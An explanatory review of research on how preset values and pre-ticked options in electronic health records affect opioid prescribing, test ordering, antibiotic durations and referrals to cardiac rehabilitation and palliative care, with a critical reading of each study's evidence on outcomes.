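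The community clinics were already at 44% when they adopted the default. The estimated jump there was 7 points, with an interval from −2 to 17. Ancker and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, in which a default changes little because most people already comply. But 44% leaves plenty of room for an increase, and the interval includes the 11 points found at Weill Cornell. The clinics wrote about a fifth as many prescriptions as Weill Cornell, so the study could have missed an effect of the same size.

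The default saved the clinics work. A three-day prescription took 9 keystrokes and clicks instead of 24, and staff wrote almost the same number of these prescriptions in the six months after the change as in the six months before.

### Taking the default away

Some hospitals have instead removed the default and left the quantity field blank. In *By Default*, Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues (2018) studied an academic emergency department that removed a default of 20 tablets in January 2014 without telling its staff. The share of prescriptions for exactly 20 tablets fell from 50% to 22.8%. The share for fewer than 20 rose from 42.9% to 68.4%, the share for more than 20 rose from 7.1% to 8.8%, and the median fell from 20 tablets to 15.

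The number of opioid prescriptions also fell, from 152 to 107 per 1,000 adults sent home. Removing the preset quantity is very unlikely to have caused this, because clinicians see the quantity field only after deciding to prescribe. Something else was therefore changing in the department, and it may explain part of the fall in the median, though probably not the sharp drop in prescriptions for exactly 20 tablets.

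An emergency department in Memphis removed the same default in March 2018. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, compared 2,468 prescriptions from the four months before and the four months after the change. The average prescription fell from 18.16 tablets to 15.35, and the median from 20 to 12. The reduction was 3.28 tablets after adjustment for differences in patients and prescribers. Surgical residents and some other surgical staff did not change how many tablets they prescribed. The study had no comparison group.

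Removing the default had very little effect in two other studies. Zwank and colleagues (2017) studied an emergency department that removed a default of 15 tablets. Slovis and colleagues report that the average prescription there then rose slightly, from 15.31 to 15.77 tablets. Villwock and colleagues (2020) studied patients leaving hospital, and Lord and colleagues describe the effect as minimal.

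The Zwank result and the result of Santistevan and colleagues are compatible if clinicians return to the quantity they prefer when the field is empty, although Slovis and colleagues treat the two results as contradictory. In emergency departments that quantity seems to be about 11 to 16 tablets. The Penn departments had medians of 11.3 and 12.6 before they got a default. The two departments that removed a default of 20 ended with medians of 15 and 12, and the one that removed a default of 15 ended with an average just under 16. If so, the default of 20 had been increasing the quantities prescribed, while the default of 15 was close to what clinicians would have written anyway, so removing it changed nothing. Lord and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the weak results and also cite greater awareness of opioid risks by that time.

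The choice between lowering a high default and removing it depends partly on how much quantities vary between prescriptions afterward. The average reductions were similar. Prescriptions fell by an average of 2.8 tablets in Memphis, which removed a default of 20, and by 2.0 in San Francisco, which lowered its default to 12, but Memphis had more room for a reduction because its starting average was four tablets higher. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely quantities vary, rose from 6.4 to 7.5 tablets in Memphis and fell from 6.8 to 5.2 in San Francisco.

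Santistevan and colleagues think more variation may be a good sign, because a sprained ankle and a broken leg don't need the same number of tablets. They contrast this with heart attacks and sepsis, where hospitals have good reason to want every doctor to do the same thing. This is sensible, but nobody checked whether the larger prescriptions went to the patients in more pain. They acknowledge that each doctor may just have replaced the hospital's number with their own habitual one.

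### Six settings in two emergency departments

In *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns*, Montoy, Coralic and colleagues (2020) randomised the default tablet quantity in two large Californian emergency departments, where 104 prescribers wrote 4,320 opioid prescriptions. Every four weeks for 20 weeks, the researchers randomly set each department's forms to open with 5 tablets, 10, 15 or an empty field, as NEJM Journal Watch describes. They also recorded prescriptions for eight weeks before and eight weeks after, under each department's usual default, which was 12 tablets in one and 20 in the other. Nobody announced the changes or told the prescribers about the study, according to the trial record, UCSF's *EMR Defaults to Nudge Opioid Prescribing*.

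For each additional tablet in the default, clinicians prescribed 0.19 more tablets (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.22). The figure would be 1 if clinicians always accepted the default and 0 if they always ignored it. A result of 0.19 could mean that every clinician moves about a fifth of the way towards the default, or that about one prescription in five matches the default exactly and the rest are unaffected by it. At Penn, an additional 23% of prescriptions were for exactly 10 tablets, which favours the second interpretation. That interpretation would also explain why the distribution of prescribed quantities changes much more than the average.

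The differences between individual defaults are less regular than a single slope implies. HCPLive reports that a default of 5 led to 1.8 fewer tablets than a default of either 10 or 15, and 2.9 fewer than a default of 20. The lower default led to clearly smaller prescriptions in 8 of the 15 possible pairs of the six settings. The effect reversed in one pair, with clinicians prescribing 1.4 more tablets under a default of 10 than under a default of 12.

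That reversal may partly reflect a department that prescribed less in general, because only one department ever had a default of 12, and only outside the randomised weeks. The default of 12 also had the highest share of prescriptions for 12 tablets or fewer, at 76.4%, above even the defaults of 5 and 10, and the default alone probably doesn't explain that. The comparisons with 20 have the same weakness.

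Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020) reports a reduction of about 2 tablets with no default, apparently compared with the default of 20. The slope predicts a similar reduction, 1.9 tablets, for lowering the default from 20 to 10, so in these departments removing a high default would have about the same effect as halving it.

The slope of 0.19 can also serve as a rough check on the before-and-after studies.

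| Change in default | Fall predicted by the slope | Fall reported |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 12 tablets, surgery (Chiu and colleagues) | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 20 to 12 tablets, emergency department (Johnson and colleagues) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 12 to 8 tablets, surgery (Consultant360) | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The reported falls are roughly the size predicted, though the two larger ones exceed the prediction. The general decline in opioid prescribing may explain part of the excess. Surgical prescriptions may also respond differently from those in the two Californian departments, where Montoy and colleagues tested no preset above 20 tablets.

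### A randomised trial with its control group

Bachhuber's trial in the Bronx used a control group to measure the general decline in opioid prescribing. Half of its 36 sites got a default of 10 tablets for new opioid prescriptions, and the other half kept the old settings. The analysis covered 21,331 patients, from six months before the change to 18 months after it. The main outcome was the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer.

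| Sites | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New default of 10 | 38.3% | 54.1% | +15.8 |
| Old settings | 28.4% | 36.0% | +7.6 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +8.2 |

Adjusting for site, prescriber and patient characteristics lowers the estimate from 8.2 to 7.6 points (confidence interval 6.1 to 9.2). Coincidentally, the rise at the control sites was also 7.6 points. If the hospital had changed every site at once and compared the years, it would have attributed 15.8 points to the default, about twice the estimated effect, and would have had no control sites from which to detect the error.

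The effect persisted, and the gap between the two groups widened by another 2.0 points in the year after the first six months. The few prescribers who worked at both kinds of site wrote 7.1% of the prescriptions after the change, which if anything made the default's effect look smaller than it was.

Bachhuber and colleagues also found similar results whether the default of 10 tablets replaced a higher default or an empty field. This makes sense because the median prescription before the trial was 15 tablets in both groups, so most clinicians were already replacing the old default of 30 where there was one, much as they would fill in an empty field.

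The trial's other main result, a reduction of 2.1 tablets per prescription (confidence interval 0.9 to 3.3), deserves less confidence because the raw averages show a difference in the opposite direction.

| Sites | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New default of 10 | 32.2 tablets | 25.3 tablets | −6.9 |
| Old settings | 45.1 tablets | 34.7 tablets | −10.4 |

The average fell by 3.5 tablets more at the sites that kept their old settings, and the proportional fall there was also slightly larger, at 23% compared with 21%. The reduction of 2.1 tablets appears only after the statistical model adjusts for differences between patients, prescribers and sites. Adjustment is legitimate, and the researchers had published their protocol in advance. But a few very large prescriptions raise these averages to two or three times the median of 15, so an estimated effect of two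 tablets depends heavily on the model.

There is another reason to be cautious about the 2.1-tablet drop in the average. If it came only from the 7.6 patients in every hundred whom the default moved down to 10 tablets, each of their prescriptions would have had to shrink by about 28 tablets, and most prescriptions weren't that large. Clinicians who stayed above 10 may also have trimmed their quantities, and the Californian slope makes a reduction of about two tablets believable. But the 7.6-point shift to 10 tablets is much better supported, because its raw and adjusted figures nearly agree.

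### Reorders and return visits

A smaller prescription is an improvement only if the patient didn't need the remaining tablets. In the Bronx trial, the default made no clear difference to the share of patients who got another opioid prescription within 30 days (0.5 percentage points higher, confidence interval −0.7 to 1.8). Primary care visits, emergency visits and hospital admissions did not change significantly. The interval for emergency visits (0.1 percentage points higher, −0.2 to 0.4) rules out a large overall increase at the medical centre's own sites. The data do not include patients who went elsewhere for more tablets, and the trial did not record patients' pain.

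Over 30 days, counting reorders, patients at the intervention sites received 2.7 fewer tablets. The total strength of those opioids fell by 15.8 MME, but the interval ran from −33.8 to 2.2, so it may not have fallen at all. The researchers suggest that the trial may have been too small to measure this outcome well, or that larger reorders may have made up for the smaller first prescriptions. The first explanation seems more likely, because larger reorders should have made the 30-day reduction smaller than the reduction in the first prescription (14.6 MME), and it was slightly bigger.

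Studies of lower defaults after surgery have found mixed effects on refills. Chiu and colleagues found no difference in refills when the default fell from 30 tablets to 12. When the seven hospitals lowered the default from 12 to 8, the share of patients who got a refill within 30 days rose from 23.2% to 25.5%. If a refill is about as large as a first prescription, the additional refills offset roughly 0.3 tablets of the 0.7-tablet reduction per patient. Women in that study received smaller prescriptions than men and got refills more often (27.5% compared with 19.9%), which suggests that some of them had been given too little. The before-and-after comparison had no control group, however, so the 2.3-point increase over a few months could have other causes.

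The least favourable finding comes from an exploratory analysis of the Bronx trial, which compared the default's effects on patients prescribed schedule II opioids with its effects on those prescribed weaker ones such as tramadol. Relative to its effect in the weaker-drug group, the default raised reorders in the schedule II group by 4.8 percentage points (confidence interval 2.4 to 7.1) and emergency visits by 1.7 points (1.1 to 2.3). It also raised the amount of opioid prescribed by the equivalent of about five oxycodone tablets. The increase in emergency visits is large, given that only 2% to 3% of all patients in the trial made one within 30 days. Bachhuber and colleagues had not expected it and suggest that some patients came back because their pain was undertreated.

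These figures are differences between two groups of patients. Across the whole trial, the default had almost no effect on emergency visits, so if it raised them among patients on the stronger drugs, it must have lowered them among the others. There is no obvious reason why fewer tramadol tablets would reduce emergency visits, so some of the gap is probably due to chance, especially as the researchers split the data in several ways.

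The concern is still medically plausible, because doctors tend to give stronger drugs to patients in worse pain, and a default of 10 tablets is the same for oxycodone as for the weaker tramadol. Bachhuber and colleagues think the results justify separate default quantities for stronger and weaker opioids.

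## What happens when a test, treatment or referral is ticked in advance?

In the larger hospital studies, changing what is ticked in advance shifted the share of patients who got a test, treatment or referral by roughly 25 to 50 percentage points. There is much less evidence that the patients were better off. Unlike a preset tablet quantity, a ticked box can determine whether a patient gets the test, treatment or referral at all.

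Researchers distinguish process outcomes (whether the order, test or visit took place) from patient outcomes (how the patient fared, such as whether she died, went home sooner or was in less pain).

### Blood tests for six invented children

In *The effect of defaults in an electronic health record*, Probst, Shaffer and Chan (2013) asked 72 providers at a children's hospital in the American Midwest to write admission orders for six fictitious patients. Each provider handled two cases with no laboratory tests ticked in advance, two with every test ticked, and two with only the tests that paediatric experts recommended. The researchers varied the order of cases and designs so that practice or fatigue would not favour any one design.

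When every test was ticked in advance, providers ordered significantly more tests, and the admission cost over $70 more than under either of the other designs. They evidently left some tests ticked that they would not have ordered themselves.

With the recommended design, providers ordered more of the recommended tests than they did from an unticked list (p = .03), but about the same number of tests in total (p = .97). If the totals were equal, the additional recommended tests must have replaced others that the experts did not recommend. Perhaps providers who saw a sensible selection felt less need to add to it.

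The children in the experiment were invented and no blood was drawn, so there were no patient outcomes to measure. Providers may also pay more or less attention to a form when the patient is not real.

### A hepatitis test at admission

The most informative trial of a ticked test in real patients comes from two Penn hospitals. Pennsylvania requires hospitals to offer hepatitis C screening to eligible patients, which at the time meant people born between 1945 and 1965. Penn first used an alert that prompted clinicians to order the test or give a reason for not ordering it. *Effect of a Default Order vs an Alert* (Mehta, Torgersen and colleagues, 2022) compared this alert with a ticked order in the admission order set. Staff would draw the blood the next morning unless the clinician opted out, which required giving a reason.

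The study was a stepped-wedge trial, in which every site starts with the old design and switches to the new one at a randomly assigned time. Sites that have not yet switched serve as the control group. This kind of trial suits a hospital system that intends to make the change everywhere anyway. The table shows the share of eligible patients for whom clinicians ordered the test in each period.

| Hospital | June to September 2020 | September 2020 to January 2021 | January to April 2021 |
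|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41.5% (alert) | 47.5% (alert) | 84.5% (ticked order) |
| B | 34.5% (alert) | 76.9% (ticked order) | 78.5% (ticked order) |

When hospital B switched, its rate rose by 36.4 points more than hospital A's. When hospital A switched later, its rate rose by 35.4 points more than hospital B's. Two hospitals are a small sample, but an unrelated cause would be unlikely to produce nearly the same jump twice, in different months.

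Across all 7,634 patients, the share with an order rose from 42.4% to 80.5%, and the share who completed the test from 38.1% to 69.9%. Some ordered tests were not completed, possibly because the patient declined or left before the blood draw. About a fifth of patients had no order under the new design, so clinicians cancelled the default for at most about that many. The new design also moved the test from an alert in a separate part of the software to a form that clinicians were already filling in, so the trial can't separate the effect of preselecting the test from the effect of moving it.

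### Taking routine tests off the form

Hospitals more often want fewer tests, so they usually untick them, remove them from a list or stop them from repeating automatically. One hospital's admission order set had let doctors order routine blood tests to repeat every day. *High-Value, Cost-Conscious Care* reports that after the hospital changed the order set, patients had 0.97 fewer tests per day, a fall of 19.4%. That implies a drop from about five tests a day to four.

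Orders have fallen further when laboratories removed a test from a profile, a bundle of tests that a clinician orders with one click. *Laboratory Demand Management Strategies*, a review, describes an 82% fall in orders for GGT, a liver enzyme, after its removal from a liver profile. At the University Hospital in Salzburg, three cardiology wards removed two heart markers from their profiles. Monthly orders fell by 66.1% for one and 75.8% for the other, although doctors could still order both separately without restriction. The Salzburg wards also received guidelines and talks about when to use the tests, so the change to the profiles doesn't account for the whole fall. But falls this large suggest that many clinicians had ordered the profiles without specifically wanting every test in them.

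*The effect of a test ordering software intervention*, a randomised trial, supports the same conclusion. Some family physicians received software with certain tests removed from the shortcut menu, and their orders for those tests fell from 31.3 to 13.9 per 100 consultations. Orders by physicians with the usual software fell from 33.8 to 30.8, a decrease smaller by 14.4 tests per 100 consultations. The new software also put red dots beside tests that an American expert panel advises against, so the menu change may not account for the entire difference.

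Unticking a test may not prevent unnecessary orders if it stays on the list. In a simulation reported in *Standard admission order sets promote ordering of unnecessary investigations* (Leis, Frost and Bryce, 2017), trainees and senior physicians were more likely to order an unnecessary test for a heart patient when the order set included it as an option. The same seems to have happened in practice at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which created a panel of stool tests for infectious diarrhoea that included an enterovirus test, despite little evidence for using it for this purpose. *The Power of Suggestion* (L'Etoile, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an immediate, significant rise in orders for the enterovirus test once the panel existed. The hospital later removed it.

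Removing an item works less well when clinicians know the old list by heart. After a short education session, one cardiac surgery department removed urine tests from its checklist for patients awaiting surgery. *If you don't test, they will not treat* reports 190 fewer urinalyses and 205 fewer cultures afterwards, but some staff were slow to adopt the change, most often trainees who had missed the session.

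### Radiotherapy without daily scans

Palliative radiotherapy aims to relieve symptoms such as pain or bleeding from advanced cancer. Radiation oncologists need daily images during curative treatment. At Penn, they also took daily images during palliative treatment, largely out of habit, although national guidelines had recommended weekly imaging for palliative patients since 2016.

Sonam Sharma and colleagues tested a default meant to curb this habit in a stepped-wedge trial published in *JAMA Oncology* in 2019. Ingram (2019) reported for MedPage Today that the trial involved 21 radiation oncologists at five practices and 1,188 courses of treatment for 1,019 patients. The new default order specified no daily imaging, but physicians could choose another frequency. The university clinic received the default first, followed by the community clinics.

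The share of courses with daily imaging, which the researchers defined as imaging at least 80% of the time, fell from 68% to 32%. It fell more at the university (67.2% to 28.8%) than in the community clinics (69.4% to 42.3%). Physicians now had to choose daily imaging themselves, so they appear to have overridden the default in about a third of courses.

The adjusted result is smaller than the halving of daily imaging described in press coverage. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.77). At a rate of 68%, the odds are about 2.1 courses with daily imaging for each course without it. Multiplying by 0.43 gives odds of 0.91, or a rate of about 48%. The fall would be 20 percentage points, compared with 36 in the raw figures. This rough conversion suggests that daily imaging was already declining, as one would expect soon after a new guideline. The department also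 held a session to announce the default, so the trial tested the session and the default together.

### How many days of antibiotics?

The default length of an antibiotic course can determine whether a patient is still taking the drug on day six or day ten. Many infections clear up with five days of treatment, but doctors often prescribe seven to fourteen. Hospitals have recently begun to preset shorter courses, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 report the results. None of them randomised clinicians or sites, and there seems to be no randomised trial of default antibiotic duration yet.

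Default durations can be set for all oral antibiotics together, for particular drugs or for particular infections. Chandler, Cubillos and colleagues (2026), in *Defaults by Design*, studied a five-day default for every oral antibiotic at five American emergency departments, comparing 2022 with 2023. Boton, Zunic and colleagues (2026) studied new default durations for the 13 most common outpatient antibiotics at NYU Langone Health, along with buttons for short courses. Nothdurft, Paino and Philip (2026), in *Preset Antibiotic Durations for Common Infections in Urgent Care Clinics*, studied defaults for common infections that their hospital introduced together with educational packets about the harms of long courses.

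All three studies compare the same months in different years, which matters because respiratory infections are seasonal. *Impact of multifaceted clinical decision support and education on antibiotic duration*, from a hospital in Riyadh, instead compares June to December 2021 with January to June 2022. Any change between those periods could partly reflect a different mix of winter and summer infections.

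Vanderbilt's children's hospital used active choice instead of a default. From May 2022, clinicians there had to enter a duration with every inpatient antibiotic order. In *Requiring durations of therapy at the time of antibiotic order entry*, Wright, Gillon and colleagues (2025) looked at empiric orders, which doctors write before they know which germ is responsible. Antibiotic use on these orders fell by 23%, from 154 to 119 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days (confidence interval for the fall, 14 to 55.7 days). This was another before-and-after comparison. If the result is right, some of the excess came from orders that continued because nobody had entered an end date, and a hospital can prevent that without setting a default duration for everyone.

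### Referrals that happen unless someone objects

Cardiac rehabilitation is a supervised programme for people recovering from a heart attack, heart surgery or similar events. It reduces deaths and readmissions, yet a quarter of American hospitals refer fewer than 20% of eligible patients. In January 2017, one of three Penn hospitals switched from opt-in to opt-out referral. Software identified eligible patients and alerted ward staff by text message. Cardiologists signed a prepared order during rounds, and staff then met the patient to arrange a place.

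The American College of Cardiology's *Technology-Based Process Boosts Cardiac Rehab Referral Rates* (2018) reports an early rise in the referral rate from 12% to 75% in nine months. Adusumalli, Jolly and colleagues (2021), in *Referral Rates for Cardiac Rehabilitation Among Eligible Inpatients*, followed 2,832 patients at all three hospitals until the end of 2018. By then the rate was 85.7% at the hospital with the new process and 31.6% at the other two. Using a difference-in-differences analysis, they estimated that the process raised the rate by 47 percentage points (confidence interval 39.2 to 55.1). Referrals also rose at the other two hospitals in 2017, possibly because cardiologists there had heard about the results, and in that case the estimate would be too low.

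The study doesn't give the number of cardiologists who opted out, but only about one eligible patient in seven went without a referral at the end. The process wasn't quite opt-out, because a cardiologist still had to sign the order. It was closer to a pended order that staff presented at the right moment. It was introduced along with text messages, a new routine on rounds and leaflets for patients, so the 47-point change reflects the entire package.

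The largest trial of a default referral was in palliative care, which focuses on relieving symptoms and on what the patient wants from treatment. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports this stepped-wedge trial, which ran at 11 American hospitals between 2016 and 2018. It enrolled 34,239 patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. The default changed the consultation from opt-in to opt-out.

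In the main analysis, which covered the 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours, the share who saw a palliative care team rose from 16.6% to 43.9%. They saw the team 1.2 days earlier on average. *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care* (Raeke, 2024), the university's own account of the trial, reports that clinicians cancelled the default for fewer than 10% of the patients for whom the software generated it.

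Clinicians therefore let more than nine in ten of these orders stand, yet fewer than half of the patients got a consultation, so counting only orders would have made the default look far more successful. Raeke suggests limited staff as one reason. By design, the trial required no additional palliative care staff, and a default can create orders much faster than a hospital can hire people to carry them out.

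### Did the patients fare better?

The main outcome of the palliative care trial was length of stay, with deaths counted as the longest stays so that an early death would not count as a quick recovery. Length of stay did not change significantly. The median was 0.53% shorter under the default, with a confidence interval from 3.51% shorter to 2.53% longer. Deaths in hospital were also similar, at 4.7% under the default and 4.2% under usual care, and the small difference reversed after adjustment.

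Raeke also reports a more hopeful secondary analysis, in which consultation shortened the median stay by 9.6% among patients who got one only because of the default. Nobody can identify those patients individually, so the estimate depends on assumptions, chiefly that the default affected length of stay only through the consultation. The estimate also fits poorly with the main result. The default led to consultations for about 27 more patients in every 100. If their stays shortened by 9.6% and nobody else's changed, the overall fall should be about 2.6%, roughly five times what the trial found. Medians don't average this neatly, and the confidence interval includes both figures, but the main result deserves more weight.

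Patients in the default group did have higher odds of two other outcomes, leaving with a do-not-resuscitate order (odds ratio 1.40, confidence interval 1.21 to 1.63) and going to a hospice (1.30, 1.07 to 1.57). Raeke interprets the hospice result as a sign of better care at the end of life. This is reasonable if the patients wanted hospice care, and finding out what they want is a large part of a palliative consultation. But a hospice discharge in the chart doesn't by itself show that the patient wanted it.

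The same pattern appears beyond this trial. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of nudges that encourage clinicians to talk with seriously ill patients about treatment goals. The nudges roughly tripled the odds that a clinician documented such a talk. Palliative care referrals rose significantly in 5 of the 19 studies that counted them, and length of stay did not change in any of the 5 that measured it. Most of these nudges were reminders, and only one study used a default alone. Poco and colleagues suggest that clinicians may find defaults less acceptable in serious illness. The low cancellation rate in Courtright's trial is evidence against that, unless many clinicians didn't notice the order. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), a later trial, found less cancer drug treatment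 near the end of life when an algorithm triggered the default referral (6% of patients against 16%).

Patients with hepatitis C can drop out at several steps between a preselected test and successful treatment. The drugs cure more than 95% of those who take them. During the trial, Penn's follow-up team learned of 49 patients with active infection, under the alert or the default, and approached 46. Of these, 39 reached a clinician who could treat them, 27 of them within Penn's system. Those clinicians prescribed the drugs to 16, and Penn's pharmacy filled 12 of the prescriptions. Some of the others may have got treatment elsewhere. The default can bring more people into this process, but it doesn't affect the later steps, which Penn had set up a dedicated team to manage.

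Adusumalli and colleagues measured referrals to cardiac rehabilitation but had no data on whether patients attended. Rehabilitation saves lives only if patients go, and a patient whose cardiologist signed a prepared form may be less committed than one whose cardiologist raised it unprompted. If so, attendance would have risen less than referrals, which rose by 47 points.

When the aim is to remove unnecessary care, patient outcomes only have to stay the same. *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit*, a review, describes a unit that withdrew routine admission panels as part of a wider programme. Tests per patient-day fell by 20%, with no increase in deaths or complications. For antibiotics, *Impact of order set implementation on appropriate treatment of community-acquired pneumonia (CAP)* found that a new order set improved treatment mainly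 by correcting its duration, and that shorter courses were not associated with worse outcomes. Neither result comes from a randomised comparison, and a small increase in deaths would be hard to detect in a single hospital unit.

Penn has since designed a trial with a patient outcome as its main measure, the number of days patients spend out of hospital over six months. *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge (2023)*, a registry entry, describes a stepped-wedge trial at six Penn hospitals in which the software prompts clinicians either to provide palliative care themselves or to call in specialists. Letting the patient's own team provide this care may ease the shortage of specialists that probably limited the effect of the earlier default.

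### A box that suits most patients

A default that is right for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and the order rate alone doesn't show whether the right patients got the order. Suppose a drug suits 90 patients in every 100. Without the tick, clinicians order it for 45 of those 90 and for 1 of the other 10. With the tick, they order it for 80 of the 90 and for 5 of the 10. The order rate rises from 46% to 85%. Thirty-five more patients get a drug they need, and four more get one they don't. Whether the default is worth using depends on what the drug does to those four. An unnecessary blood test wastes a little money and may cause a false alarm, so hospitals can tolerate more errors with a ticked test than with a ticked drug that could cause a bleed.

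In the hepatitis trial, 1.7% of completed tests found active infection under the alert, compared with 1.5% under the default. This suggests that the additional patients were nearly as likely to be infected as those whom clinicians had chosen to test before. Penn ran about 80 additional tests for each additional infection it found. However, there were few infections, and the increase was not quite statistically significant (P = .06).

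This default probably kept its yield because the software showed the box only for patients in the right age group with no record of an earlier test or diagnosis. The cardiac and palliative programmes also selected patients by diagnosis before proposing anything. The experiment by Probst and colleagues also suggests that selection matters. Ticking every test added cost, while ticking only the tests experts had selected improved the choice of tests with no detectable increase in their number.

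It is not yet clear how specific antibiotic defaults need to be. A single five-day setting for every oral antibiotic is easy to build, but some infections need longer treatment, and a doctor who overlooks the field will undertreat them. Durations tied to the diagnosis avoid much of that risk if the doctor enters the right diagnosis first, but they need more updating as the evidence changes. Ciarkowski, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining antibiotic use in community acquired pneumonia*, cite evidence that three days of antibiotics in total is safe for hospital patients with pneumonia, and their hospital in Utah has already rewritten its order set to match.

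## Why do clinicians keep a default, and when do they not?

Clinicians seem to keep a default mostly because changing it takes a little effort or attention and they don't mind much either way. When they do mind, they usually change it. This is an inference from patterns in the orders, because the software records what a clinician signed but not why. The main possible reasons are that a default saves work, that clinicians read it as a recommendation, that their own estimate shifts towards the number on the screen, and that they don't notice it. No trial in real care seems to have set out to separate these reasons.

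### Four explanations

Accepting a preset value saves a clinician clicks and typing. If that explains why clinicians keep defaults, they should keep the exact value on the screen, and they should choose that value less often once accepting it no longer saves effort. At Penn's emergency departments, a new default of 10 tablets increased prescriptions for exactly 10 and reduced those for slightly more or slightly fewer. In Memphis, Lord and colleagues report that prescribers' preference for exactly 20 tablets fell by 65% once the field opened empty and 20 took as much typing as 12.

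However, replacing a default number takes only a few seconds, and getting a brand-name drug takes about one click. Saving so little effort can explain large effects only if most clinicians hardly care which option the patient gets.

A preset value can also look like advice from the hospital or from colleagues. If clinicians take it that way, they would follow it more closely when they trust whoever chose it, and trainees would follow it most. They would also presumably remember some of the advice after the default was removed. The experiment with six invented children gives this explanation some support, since providers who saw the experts' tests already ticked ordered more of those tests without ordering more in total. Evidence from real wards is less favourable. Orders for platelet counts fell back to their old level when the hospital withdrew that default, and New York clinicians went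 on selecting brand-name drugs nearly as often as before the software began replacing them.

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen, even an arbitrary one. If it affects clinicians who type their own quantity, a doctor who would have written 20 might write 15 when the screen shows 10. Anchoring may have some effect, but the tablet studies can be explained without it. The surgeons whose default fell from 30 tablets to 12 settled at a median of 20, which could reflect anchoring, but could also mean that surgeons who had been accepting 30 had always wanted 20 and found 12 too few. When the default in San Francisco fell by eight tablets, physicians' average fell by 1.2, as it would if about 15% of their prescriptions followed the default and the rest stayed the same. Anchoring also can't explain why clinicians keep a ticked blood test or a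 generic drug, because those defaults have no number to anchor on.

Clinicians who don't notice a default also leave it unchanged, so order records can't distinguish inattention from saved effort. But a clinician who hasn't noticed a value will leave it in place even when she would have rejected it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by making a field more conspicuous without changing the work needed to edit it. If clinicians then edited it more often, some of them had been overlooking it. The San Francisco default worked even though the staff knew about it, but clinicians who know a default exists may still overlook it at the end of a night shift.

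These explanations can apply together, and the mix probably varies with the type of order. A tired doctor may glance at a default of "10 tablets", assume that someone sensible chose it, and keep it partly to avoid typing.

### Who changed in Memphis

Lord and colleagues report how removing the 20-tablet default affected each of six groups of prescribers. Advanced practice providers are nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

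| Prescribers | Change in tablets per prescription | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency advanced practice providers | −6.25 | −8.02 to −4.49 |
| Surgical attendings | −5.34 | −7.36 to −3.33 |
| Emergency residents | −5.11 | −7.03 to −3.18 |
| Emergency attendings | −4.87 | −6.52 to −3.23 |
| Surgical residents | −0.27 | −1.88 to 1.33 |
| Surgical advanced practice providers | −0.17 | −1.91 to 1.56 |

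Four of these groups cut their prescriptions by five or six tablets and two barely changed, so the overall fall of about three tablets doesn't describe any one group. Surgical residents barely changed and wrote more of the prescriptions than any other group, which made the overall fall much smaller.

Surgical residents prescribed about as much with an empty field as they had with the default, so by then they apparently wanted to prescribe that amount. Lord and colleagues suggest that 20 tablets may have suited their patients, or that the residents may have learned from the old default that 20 was normal. They lean towards the second explanation, because surgical attendings treated similar patients and cut their prescriptions by more than five tablets. If so, a default can act as a recommendation and have a lasting effect on clinicians who are still learning.

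The evidence for this is thin. Emergency residents, who are also trainees, cut their prescriptions as much as their seniors did. Surgical residents may have seen patients with worse injuries than the attendings saw, and the study had no data on diagnosis, injury severity or pain. Prescribers in different roles also got different amounts of feedback on their opioid prescribing.

Other opioid studies don't show a consistent pattern by seniority or specialty. In San Francisco, the average fell least for physicians, and surgeons at Weill Cornell responded much like everyone else.

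### Defaults outside medicine

Psychologists and economists have studied defaults in many other settings. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from half to roughly three-quarters. The effects varied widely, and several studies found no significant effect. Defaults worked better when people saw them as the designer's recommendation or as the status quo. This supports the recommendation explanation more strongly than the hospital results do, perhaps because consumers have more reason than doctors to think the form's designer knows more than they do.

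Averages like this may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges of every kind and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. They saw signs of publication bias but still concluded that nudges work. In *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a statistical model that corrects for missing unfavourable results, and the average fell to 0.04. If half of people would make a choice without a nudge, an effect of 0.43 would raise that share to a little over two-thirds, while an effect of 0.04 would raise it to about 52%.

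Maier's group also pointed out that the effects vary so much that some nudges may work well while others do nothing. An average over reminders, labels and defaults is therefore a poor guide to any one of them. Publication bias is unlikely to explain an effect as large and as completely reversed as the platelet-count default's, but it is a much more serious concern for a prompt that seems to add five points.

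Hospital research is open to the same doubt. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* found that 19 of 24 nudges reportedly improved care, but rated only one of the 18 studies as having a low risk of bias.

### Six nudges that changed nothing

One promising result, on overtreatment of older people with type 2 diabetes, disappeared when researchers tested it properly. Drugs that push blood sugar too low can cause falls and other harm, so the American Geriatrics Society recommends looser blood sugar targets for older patients. Following that advice often means lowering a dose or stopping a drug.

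NYU Langone Health, a hospital system based in New York, built six tools to encourage this. Belli, Troxel and colleagues (2021), in *A Behavioral Economics–Electronic Health Record Module to Promote Appropriate Diabetes Management*, describe them:

- An advisory in the chart gave the recommended treatment for someone with the patient's life expectancy.
- An alert on refill requests suggested switching to metformin, a common first-line drug, or lowering the dose.
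- Another alert appeared beside new results for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months.
- Metformin moved to the top of the list of first-line diabetes drugs.
- A monthly email compared each clinician with colleagues.
- A monthly campaign taught the guideline through flashcards and animations modelled on television game shows.
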